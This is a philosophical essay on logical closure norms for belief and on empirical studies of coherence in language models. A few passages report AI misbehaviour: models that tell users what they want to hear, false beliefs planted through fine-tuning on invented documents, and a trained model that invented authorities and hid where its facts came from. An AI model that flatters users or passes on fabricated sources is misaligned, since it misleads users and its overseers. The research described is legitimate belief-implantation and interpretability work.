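The doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of the doubts about the premises. If Ana has a credence of 0.9 in the rule and 0.9 in the date, her credence that the library is shut should be at least 0.8. With 100 premises at 0.99 each, the doubts add up to 1, so the minimum is zero and the author may think it quite unlikely that her book is free of mistakes. The minimum has to be this low because each premise in the lottery also has a credence of 0.99, and the probability that every ticket loses is zero.

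Field's principle is still too demanding about logical truths. A logical truth follows from no premises, so $n=0$ and the formula requires a credence of 1 in it, however hard it is to prove.

### Bridge principles

In an unpublished paper of 2004, John MacFarlane looked for something better than the closure norm. He uses the term "bridge principle" for any principle that links facts about logical consequence to norms on belief. These principles vary in four ways:

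- Strength: the believer ought to do something, may do it, or only has a reason to do it.
- Demand: the believer is to believe the conclusion, or just not to disbelieve it.
- Scope: the norm may apply to the attitude towards the conclusion alone, to the combination of attitudes, or separately to the premises and the conclusion.
- Knowledge: the norm may apply to every implication or only to those the believer knows of.

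The first three give 18 principles, and the last doubles the number to 36. Three of them show what the choices achieve:

1. Known closure. If S knows that $A_1,\dots,A_n$ imply $C$, and S believes $A_1,\dots,A_n$, then S ought to believe $C$.
2. The wide-scope ban. If $A_1,\dots,A_n$ imply $C$, then S ought not to believe $A_1,\dots,A_n$ while disbelieving $C$.
3. The known reason. If S knows that $A_1,\dots,A_n$ imply $C$, then S has a reason not to believe $A_1,\dots,A_n$ while disbelieving $C$.

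| Objection | Known closure | Wide-scope ban | Known reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may be better to drop a premise | fails | survives | survives |
| Every belief implies itself | fails | survives | survives |
| Trivial consequences clutter the mind | fails | survives | survives |
| Some consequences are too hard to find | survives | fails | survives |
| The preface paradox | fails | fails | survives |

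Under known closure, people must accept every consequence of their beliefs except those they can't find. Ana knows what the rule and the date imply, so she would still have to believe that the library is shut, even while talking to the librarian.

The wide-scope ban lets her give up the rule instead, and having no opinion about socks and flying pigs doesn't violate it. But the people who disbelieved in Peano's curve did violate it, since they accepted premises that implied the curve's existence. The author also violates it, because she believes all 100 claims and disbelieves their conjunction. MacFarlane accepts this result. He thinks the author has conflicting obligations to logic and to the evidence that she makes mistakes, so she falls short whatever she does.

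The known reason avoids this because the author's evidence of her own fallibility can outweigh it. But it demands little. If Ana believes the rule and the date, sees what follows, and insists for no particular reason that the library is open, most people would say she has made a mistake. Saying only that she had a reason to think otherwise seems too mild.

Broome argued that requirements of rationality have wide scope in general. In its positive form, such a requirement would forbid Ana to believe the rule and the date without believing that the library is shut. In *The Prescriptivity of Conscious Belief*, Buleandra (2011) defends a norm of this kind for conscious beliefs. It says that a person should accept what follows from their beliefs or revise those beliefs, with allowances for limited time and logical ability. The positive form requires more of Ana than the ban does, because if she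 has to decide whether to set out with her book, she can't satisfy it by keeping both beliefs and suspending judgement about whether the library is shut.

It also brings back the clutter, unless it applies only to questions that matter to the believer. That condition should determine when the requirement applies, rather than be part of what is required. If it were part of what is required, Ana could comply by ceasing to care whether the library is open. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues find the same oddity in a wide-scope version of Friedman's norm.

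Skovgaard Olsen suggests keeping closure and consistency but applying them from the point of view of Brandom's scorekeeper. If a speaker says that Berlin is north of the town of Behrendorf and that Copenhagen is south of it, a listener can object that Berlin would then be north of Copenhagen, which is false. The speaker may never have thought of this, but if they accept that they have to answer the objection, they show that they recognise the norm, even if they couldn't have applied it unaided. This works well for consequences that someone in the conversation can find. But when a proof is too long for anyone to work through, no listener can raise the objection, so the supposed commitment makes no difference to what anyone may say.

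### Minimal rationality

Some of the disagreement comes from using one norm for several purposes. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes directions that a person could follow while reasoning from norms for assessing that person. Many defenders of consistency mean it only as a standard of perfect rationality and don't imply that people are to blame for falling short. Levi's distinction between commitment and performance likewise allows closure to be the standard for believers who can't meet it. But a standard of this sort doesn't help Ana decide how long to keep thinking.

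In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak asks how little rationality an agent needs to have beliefs. He argues that it must make some of the inferences that would be useful to it, but need not make all of them, and that it must sometimes remove an inconsistency. People are in what he calls the "finitary predicament", with fixed limits on their time and memory, and no agent with such limits could make every useful inference and remove every inconsistency.

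Philosophers who think logical norms are part of what thinking is make a similar allowance. They compare these norms to the rules of chess, where a player who makes an illegal move is still playing chess if she takes it back when her opponent objects. William Taschek, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that a thinker be able to recognise logical mistakes, with prompting if necessary. An artificial agent that withdraws its plan for Monday when a user mentions the public holiday would show some of this ability, while the library database would show none.

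But Cherniak's condition is about what it takes to have beliefs, and an agent can easily meet it while failing to make an inference that it ought to make. Ana draws thousands of sound conclusions in a week, but that doesn't excuse her for overlooking this one.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Programmers need to represent both what a reasoning program believes and what follows from those beliefs. The standard logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka began, treats a belief as a sentence that is true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, kept this definition for implicit belief and gave a weaker one for explicit belief, as a sentence that is true in every "situation" the agent allows. Unlike in a world, a sentence in a situation can be neither true nor false,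 or both.

Suppose a program stores the rule, as it applies to Monday, and the date:

- Monday is not a public holiday, or the library is shut on Monday.
- Monday is a public holiday.

In a muddled situation where Monday both is and is not a public holiday, both stored sentences hold, but nothing makes it true that the library is shut. The program therefore believes "The library is shut on Monday" implicitly but not explicitly. For a similar reason, a program that explicitly believed a contradiction would not explicitly believe every other sentence.

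The weaker definition is also easier to compute. When the sentences consist of alternatives joined by "or", as these do, the program can answer a query by checking whether each clause of the query contains one of the stored clauses. "The library is shut on Monday" contains neither stored clause, so the answer is no, even though this is the consequence Ana needs. "Monday is a public holiday or pigs can fly" contains the stored clause about the date, so it counts as an explicit belief under Levesque's definition, even though it is of no use to her.

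In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern require an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. This removes the sentence about pigs, but only for an agent that has never heard of pigs. In *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, Lorini and Romero take the simpler approach of keeping a list of the agent's beliefs. Beliefs on the list are explicit, and whatever a reasoner could deduce from them is implicit.

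Harman counts as implicit beliefs only what a person's explicit beliefs obviously imply, whereas Levesque also counts a theorem whose proof is impossibly long, as Levi does in $K$. Levesque's distinction between explicit and implicit belief gives programmers an exact description of everything a program could be asked to accept, but no logic of this kind determines how much of it the program ought to make explicit.

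### What no program can check

The obvious way to test a set of sentences for consistency is to check every combination of true and false for its basic sentences. With $n$ basic sentences there are $2^n$ combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Testing 138 independent sentences would take this computer longer than the universe has existed.

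Cleverer methods can often handle many thousands of basic sentences because they skip most of the combinations, but no known method is quick in every case. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a given combination is easy to check, and that a method that always quickly finds a working combination when one exists would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

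First-order logic deals with sentences about "all" and "some", such as the rule that the library closes on every public holiday. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program, however long it runs, can decide for every set of premises and every conclusion in this logic whether the conclusion follows. A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find one if it exists, but if there isn't one, the search may never end. So a program with unlimited time could find any contradiction in its beliefs but could not always establish that there was none.

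These results concern the hardest cases. A program can still easily answer simple questions, such as whether the library is shut on Monday. But the results show that it is unreasonable to require a machine or a person to accept everything that follows from their beliefs, or to guarantee that those beliefs are consistent.

### Improvement over time

One response is to judge an agent by whether its beliefs improve over time, rather than by what it accepts at any given moment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and refines the probabilities as a separate process proves more theorems. The paper explains this as a market in which a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for a sentence is the price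 at which it will buy or sell a share. An algorithm is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no trader who risks a limited amount and uses a strategy that is quick to compute can make unlimited profits from it.

To see how this enforces coherence, suppose the algorithm prices a sentence and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell it one share of each for $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whichever is true, making a certain profit of 20 cents. If the algorithm repeated this mistake forever, the profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor must eventually correct it. Its prices may still be incoherent on any particular day.

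Under the same pressure, the algorithm also learns about things it can't yet prove. It may be unable to compute a very distant digit of π, for example. If such digits show no pattern that a quick strategy could use, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to settle at about ten cents, because at 30 cents traders could keep selling and win nine times out of ten. The algorithm can also learn to predict patterns in the results of long computations before it has time to run them. A shorter paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, calls this outpacing the deductive process. A logical inductor may be unsure of a logical truth until it has had time to learn better, whereas Field's principle requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth from the start.

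This standard applies only in the long run. A logical inductor can make any finite number of bad mistakes, so no single failure violates the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use. It shows that an agent can be coherently uncertain about logic and improve, which closure doesn't allow for, but it doesn't help us decide whether Ana should have seen the consequence by breakfast.

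### Whether more computing power means owing more

Greater speed and memory would remove only some of Harman's objections. An agent could derive more consequences and store trivial ones more easily. But this wouldn't change what Ana should do after her telephone call, or solve the author's problem, which is that her evidence is fallible however much computing power she has. So closure is the wrong norm even for an ideal reasoner, unless that reasoner, like Levi's, is also certain of everything it believes.

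Even under a modest norm, a more capable agent may be obliged to accept more consequences of its beliefs. This follows from Helton's version of "ought" implies "can", since an agent with better mechanisms can draw more of those consequences. People judge one another in a similar way. If a pharmacist and a customer have read the same two leaflets, which together imply that two medicines are dangerous in combination, the pharmacist has less excuse for missing it. On Levi's view, the two readers have the same commitments and differ only in how well they can be expected to perform. The practical advice on either view is that the better reasoner should draw the conclusion.

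Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, criticises a pattern of argument in *Change in View*, in which Harman compares two methods of revising beliefs, finds one too hard, and concludes that the other must be the rational one. Harman's case against reasoning with probabilities includes an argument of this kind, since the memory and computation required can grow exponentially. If difficulty determined which method was rational, adding memory to a machine could make an irrational method the rational one. It seems better to say that difficulty excuses an agent from using the better method until that method becomes feasible.

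Extra computing power also helps less than one might expect. If a machine checks consistency by going through every combination of truth values, a millionfold increase in speed lets it handle only about 20 more basic sentences in the same time, because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. And an agent that could find a consequence by computing for an hour need not always do so. It would be reasonable to spend an hour checking the load on a bridge, but absurd to spend one planning a trip to the library. How much an agent ought to work out therefore depends on its abilities, the stakes and the effort required. A norm that allows for all this would forbid an agent to rely on its premises while ignoring a conclusion that bears on its task, if it has seen that conclusion or could find it with reasonable effort. "Reasonable" is vague, but so was the "sufficiently wide class" of consequences that McCarthy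 wanted the advice taker to draw.

Because storage is cheap, a machine has less reason than a person to save space by not accepting consequences of its beliefs. But Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that storage is the main problem even for people. They think the more pressing problem may be that clutter makes thinking slower and less accurate. That problem does affect artificial agents. Suppose an agent's memory search returns the ten entries closest to a query. If the agent has saved a hundred sentences that begin "The library is shut on Monday or", they may fill the results and leave out the notice that the library is open, so the agent has good reason not to save them.

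Clutter is a reason not to store consequences in advance, and a program can avoid it by working them out when it needs them. If a user asks whether the library is open on Monday, and the agent has the rule and the date in front of it, clutter is no excuse for failing to combine them. Sometimes an agent ought to raise the question itself. If a user asks it to return a book on Monday, it should check the opening hours even though the user hasn't asked about them, because the errand is pointless if the library is closed.

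## Whether language models accept what follows from what they hold

An agent that has in mind both that the library closes on every public holiday and that Monday is one ought to conclude that the library is closed on Monday. We can test whether a language model does this by asking it. If it states both premises but then says that the library is open on Monday, it seems to have missed a consequence of what it believes. But the three answers might come from unconnected pieces of learned text, without the model believing any of them.

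Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give further reasons why asking a model is not enough. Fine-tuning makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, so an answer may reflect the user's opinion. With people, economists avoid this problem by offering bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably thinks P more likely. A model can't collect the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would want one. But researchers can read and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that uses only the model's internal activity to predict whether the model takes a sentence to be true.

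They set four conditions for such a state to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about plain facts that the model should know.
- Coherence: the state is roughly consistent, extends to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", and stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
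- Use: the model relies on the state in deciding what to write.

A state can meet each condition to varying degrees, and no single condition is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on their own test sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Coherence alone is too weak because a probe that detected what is true in a consistent work of fiction would also pass. Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering the state and observing the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes the model recommend a newspaper instead,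 the model was relying on that state.

Coherence has to be a matter of degree, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate models' conditional beliefs and checked whether they satisfied four inequalities, with a tolerance of one part in a hundred million. No model passed in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject, but it is hard to imagine anything passing such a strict test.

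Davidson thought that coherence is a condition of belief. If he was right, a model that misses enough consequences has no beliefs, so it can't be at fault for missing them. Levi would call the same misses lapses in performance, provided the model has commitments. A failure rate doesn't settle which description is right. It helps more to know when the model fails, and whether it stops failing when given more time or the relevant facts in its prompt.

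### Premises in the prompt

Drawing a consequence should be easiest when the premises are in the question. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. In one question, the premises are that if it is raining the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and the model must answer whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the first premise with its logical equivalent, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Gu and Chen ran the test in April 2026, on models that now have stronger successors.

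| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

"With reasoning" means that the model works through the problem at length before answering. The right-hand column is a strict measure of consistency because it requires five correct answers. A model that got each question right 97% of the time, with randomly distributed mistakes, would get all five right only 86% of the time. Most of the scores in that column could therefore reflect an ordinary rate of error. GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% is different because its mistakes cluster. It handled a change to the passive voice correctly in 98.7% of cases, but the reversed conditional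 in only 72.4%.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations but hurt it on questions about "all" and "some". The share of question families with all five answers right rose from 50% to 94% for the first kind and fell from 92% to 20% for the second. With reasoning, the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions, and it was wrong every time. It suspended judgement about conclusions that followed from its premises, which violates closure. This doesn't violate the wide-scope ban on believing the premises while disbelieving the conclusion, but it does violate the more demanding norm that applies once a question has come up. Without reasoning, the model got 98% of these questions right, so it had the ability that Helton requires for an obligation. If the model has commitments at all, this was a lapse in performance.

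Gu and Chen say that people also struggle with stacked negations and that the effect is much larger in language models. However, they didn't give their questions to any people. One question stacks three negations in front of the statement that cats are mammals, and many people would want to work that out on paper.

What follows from a set of records can also depend on how we read "not". If a library's calendar doesn't list Tuesday as a public holiday, one convention lets us conclude that Tuesday isn't a holiday, and another leaves the matter open. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) specified the convention and checked models' answers with a logic program. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test. The best open-source model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the convention. All the open-source models were sensitive to the order of the rules in more than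 half of the cases where Bao and colleagues shuffled them. Levi's $K$ is a set, which has no order, so such a model's answers don't correspond to a single $K$. The two frontier models show that this isn't a general limitation of language models.

### Probabilities that should fit together

Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that Monday is a public holiday, a 10% chance that the library opens if it is, and a 90% chance that it opens if it isn't. Then its probability that the library will open should be $0.3\times0.1+0.7\times0.9=0.66$. If it says 75% when someone asks outright, it is off by nine percentage points. In general, if exactly one of $h_1,\dots,h_n$ is true, the law of total probability requires that

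$$P(A)=P(h_1)\,P(A\mid h_1)+\dots+P(h_n)\,P(A\mid h_n)$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models obey this law when they have to work out the probability of each $h$ from records, such as a news source's past accuracy or an inspection log. Each probability came from a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did worst, with an average error equivalent to about nine points near the middle of the scale.

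Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from stable ones that are inconsistent with each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average error. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while more of Gemini's persisted, although the margins of error for the two overlap. On Schwitzgebel's account, an answer that changes with the wording is a reason to doubt that there is a definite belief to assess. Joyce's argument applies better to persistent errors, where a model seems to have definite credences that break the laws of probability.

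Models that reasoned at greater length were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. In every model, the least coherent answers also tended to be the least accurate. Potash points out that this is partly arithmetic, because when two ways of arriving at the same probability give different results, at least one result must be wrong. Even so, anyone who wants accurate answers has a practical reason to look for incoherence, since they can find it without knowing the right answer.

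Measured incoherence also depends on how researchers obtain a model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the probabilities that one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned to statements and to their negations, which should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.293 when the researchers took the probabilities from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when they used the probabilities the model wrote out in its replies. More than half of the apparent incoherence therefore depended on the method of measurement. This is a reason for caution about any formula that identifies credences with the probabilities of replies.

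People make incoherent probability judgements too. In the conjunction fallacy, they rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no such errors in English from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, and rates of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. The models may have learned to avoid this particular fallacy because it is a textbook example. On a less familiar test of whether estimates move in the right direction as a dose increases, all five models erred in 28% to 33% of cases.

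### Whether models act on what they say

A model could give coherent answers but not use them when making decisions. Levi does not allow believers to do this, because they must treat the same things as settled in argument and in planning. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use also rules it out.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose an action for the same patient. If a model gives two patients the same probability but tends to choose treatment for the one who turns out to be ill, its choice contains information that its stated probability leaves out. They found such gaps, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. The method requires no assumptions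 about the model's preferences, so it avoids the difficulty of paying the model.

Smolin and Wilder also compared decisions with one another. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, some of which were the same decision in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to choose whether to take a bet that paid two points for each point at risk. All three set the threshold at one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, but the strongest model showed little of this effect. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as a belief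 inferred from all the remaining questions.

These results are good evidence for belief on Dennett's account, though Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The results also don't show that a model is wrong to bet against its own stated probability. People do that too, and Smolin and Wilder note that caution about losing could explain it.

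### Facts learned in training

The tests described so far put the relevant information in the prompt. Models have more trouble with the consequences of facts stored in their weights. In the best-known demonstration, *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name. For other facts, where the name came first in training, the model was given the description and assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

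GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to name a celebrity's parent, it was right 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. The second fact follows from the first in one step, so even a modest closure norm would cover it once someone has asked.

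Later work traced much of the problem to how these models learn to predict text from left to right. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions.

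Berglund and colleagues found no such failure when the fact was in the prompt. A model that reads "A is B" there can infer "B is A", so it is able to make the inference. By Stich's test, the stored fact looks less like a belief than the same fact in the prompt does, because the model can't use it freely as a premise. Levi could answer that the model has the commitment and needs help to fulfil it. His remedies include training and prosthetic devices, and fair equivalents for a model are training it on the fact in both directions and putting a note in the prompt. People have a milder form of the problem. Someone who has learned French vocabulary by translating it into English is often slower at translating into French, but seldom has to guess.

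### Changing one fact and checking the others

Another way to test whether a model connects its facts is to change one of them. If Lionel Messi moves to a different team, for example, the country he lives in may change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues changed single facts in the weights of several models and then asked about related facts (*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, 2023). They counted only edits that had worked and follow-up questions that drew on facts the model already knew. Accuracy on these questions averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model.

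Writing "Imagine that" before the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better. With this method GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets of questions. It did much worse on facts that followed from the new one by a logical rule, such as that a new sibling has the same mother, partly because it often declined to answer. Researchers were still trying to make edits spread properly in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

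Ordinary language models are hard to test partly because nobody knows exactly what text a model was trained on, or what it ought to conclude. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a small 83-million-parameter model from scratch on 204 million tokens of text, which they had generated from about 100,000 facts. In this artificial world, some facts made others likely. For instance, where people had studied affected what they probably did for a living. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe before and after each edit.

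They then edited single facts and compared the language model with the ideal reasoner on 5,000 test cases. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new university but not the new occupation. Across all cases where a second fact should have changed, it gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the second fact 1% of the time. It also gave a high probability to the new sentence about her university but did not accept the same sentence with "is true" at the end.

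Hofweber and colleagues had suggested this kind of experiment to find out whether a model is incoherent only because its training text is. The generated text contained conflicting sentences at rates the experimenters had set. The Bayesian model learned from the same text and was coherent, so the conflicts didn't force the language model to be incoherent. But nobody had fine-tuned the language model for truth, so on the account that derives obligations from belief's aim at truth, it was arational and its incoherence broke no norm.

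There are other reasons not to call the model irrational. Hase and colleagues observe that it doesn't seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Brandom would say that such a model hasn't yet made a claim that it could contradict. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few adjustments to the weights could trigger any ability to revise beliefs, since nothing in the training teaches a model to respond to new information in that way. The 1% may therefore reflect the editing more than the model. They also ask whether language models are more like agents or databases, and note that if the models are like databases, their builders are at fault for any inconsistency.

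### Implanting a fact more thoroughly

A larger study supports the suspicion that much of the problem comes from the method of editing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights directly, or fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

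The researchers then set tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Direct editing mostly failed these tests. Prompting and the invented documents both succeeded, except with some of the most absurd facts, but only the facts implanted with documents usually survived when the researchers told the model to examine them critically. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking didn't consistently weaken the implanted facts.

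This is the kind of state to look for on Stich's account, one that combines with other information to produce conclusions on remote subjects. But Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read some of the consequences instead of working them out. The maintenance estimate is better evidence than the safety rules because it is several steps away from anything the documents were likely to contain.

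A model that had learned one of the least plausible facts, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account this is an in-between case, and there may be no answer to what the model believes about gravity. If the model does have a belief about gravity, Levi would say that the model is failing to apply that belief everywhere. Probes also distinguished most of the implanted facts from true ones, though not the most plausible implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues caution that this needn't mean the model disbelieved the facts the probes picked out, since the invented documents differed from ordinary text in other ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the further concern that a model may be playing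 the role of something that believes the implanted fact.

Fine-tuning a model for every new fact is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) therefore tried to train one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts and tested it on other false facts. Its "belief rate" on simple questions was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

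The improvement depends partly on how belief was defined. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned that it came from the prompt. The original model scored so low largely because, when it went along with a fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. On Brandom's account, naming a source is a good way to defend a claim, and someone who says "the library is open on Monday, according to the notice" may believe it as firmly as anyone. The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact. Sutradhar and Roger chose their definition because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. They also examined the models' internal activity and found that words such as "false" and "wrong", which appeared when the original model met a false fact, hardly appeared in the trained model.

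### Training for coherence

Developers can try to train incoherence out of language models. In 2023 Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson found that self-training, in which a model learns from its own output, made small language models more coherent. According to Hase and colleagues, Betz and Richardson used an artificial world with only a few objects, ordered like numbers on a line, and judged a model's new probabilities against its earlier ones.

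*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews studies of real forecasts that found many inconsistencies, even from models that reason at length. A trader could make a guaranteed profit from such forecasts, as with the badly priced sentences in logical induction. In one study, further training by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts also made the forecasts more consistent. This fits the account on which coherence matters because truth does, since rewarding a model for being right removed some of its incoherence.

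On Levi's view, a believer who fails to meet these obligations has to take steps to improve. In these studies, the researchers found the incoherence and chose the remedy. Betz and Richardson's models came closest to improving themselves, since they learned from their own answers, but the researchers had set up that procedure.

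## What should give way in a contradiction, and what machines do

Anyone who believes the rule, the date and the notice has to give up at least one of them, but logic doesn't determine which. The standard theory of belief change leaves the choice to a ranking of beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that the theory gives little guidance on where that ranking should come from. Programmers needed an answer before the theory existed, and one answer was the truth maintenance system of 1979, a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws any belief that loses its support. Its designer, the computer scientist Jon Doyle, later defended it against philosophical critics in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992).

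### A program that keeps its reasons

The program stores nodes, which stand for pieces of information, and reasons that connect them. Doyle writes a reason as $(I,O,c)$, which means that the program accepts the node $c$ if it accepts every node in the list $I$ and none in the list $O$. If both lists are empty, $c$ is a premise. If $O$ isn't empty, $c$ is an assumption, which the program accepts until it accepts a node in $O$. Everything the program accepts must rest on a non-circular chain of reasons.

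For the library, a programmer might enter these reasons:

| Accept this ($c$) | if you accept all of these ($I$) | and none of these ($O$) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | (empty) | The library is making an exception |
| The date | (empty) | (empty) |
| Shut on Monday | The rule; the date | (empty) |
| Open on Monday | The notice | (empty) |
| Contradiction | Shut on Monday; open on Monday | (empty) |

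At first the program accepts the rule, the date and "shut on Monday". Then someone enters the notice:

1. The program accepts "open on Monday", and therefore also accepts "contradiction".
2. A separate routine traces the reasons behind the contradiction, looking for assumptions. The only one it finds is the rule.
3. The routine adds a reason for "the library is making an exception", namely that Monday is a public holiday and the library is open.
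4. The program now accepts the exception, so it drops the rule. "Shut on Monday" has lost its only support and goes too, and so does the contradiction.

If the program had also concluded that the book must wait until Tuesday, it would drop that conclusion unless it had another reason for it. It would also no longer conclude that the library will be shut on Christmas Day, because it has dropped the whole rule. A programmer could prevent this by entering a separate assumption for each holiday.

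The program can reverse these changes. If the notice turns out to be last year's and someone deletes it, "open on Monday" loses its support, the exception is removed, and the program accepts the rule again. The records also avoid the problem with recovery, in which news of a burst pipe restored a rule that the believer had given up. Here, learning of a burst pipe would not bring the rule back, because no recorded reason leads from "shut on Monday" to the rule.

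The rule gave way here because the programmer had entered it as an assumption. If the date had been the only assumption, the program would have dropped the date. If both had been assumptions, it would have had to pick one. If both had been premises, it would have left the contradiction in place, because the routine never removes premises. The programmer therefore mostly decides what gives way by choosing which entries are assumptions.

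Doyle lists considerations that could guide the decision. One belief may be more specific than another, more recent, longer established, more probable, or from a higher authority. These considerations can conflict, as they do here. The notice is the most specific and recent of the three, but the rule is longer established, and an official calendar may have more authority on the date than a hurried notice. Here they seem to favour dropping the rule, since the notice is about this particular Monday and the calendar is hard to doubt.

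### Revising beliefs or keeping records in order

According to Doyle, the program has no knowledge of what its nodes mean, and the rest of the system has to tell it which ones are contradictions. Without the last line of the table, it would have gone on accepting both "shut on Monday" and "open on Monday". In an earlier paper, Doyle says that it is often convenient to think of the records as beliefs, but that the method applies to all sorts of mental structures. On its own, the program only keeps records in order, so it would make the same changes if every sentence in the library example were replaced with a serial number.

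But the program was always meant to be part of a larger one, which draws the conclusions, supplies the reasons and identifies the contradictions. Together they change what they accept according to what supports it, which meets Helton's condition on belief, but only for assumptions. Premises can't be revised this way, just as no flyer can change Sheryl's view about market day. The program is working as designed when it leaves a contradiction among its premises, so its ability to revise doesn't show that it ought to have revised.

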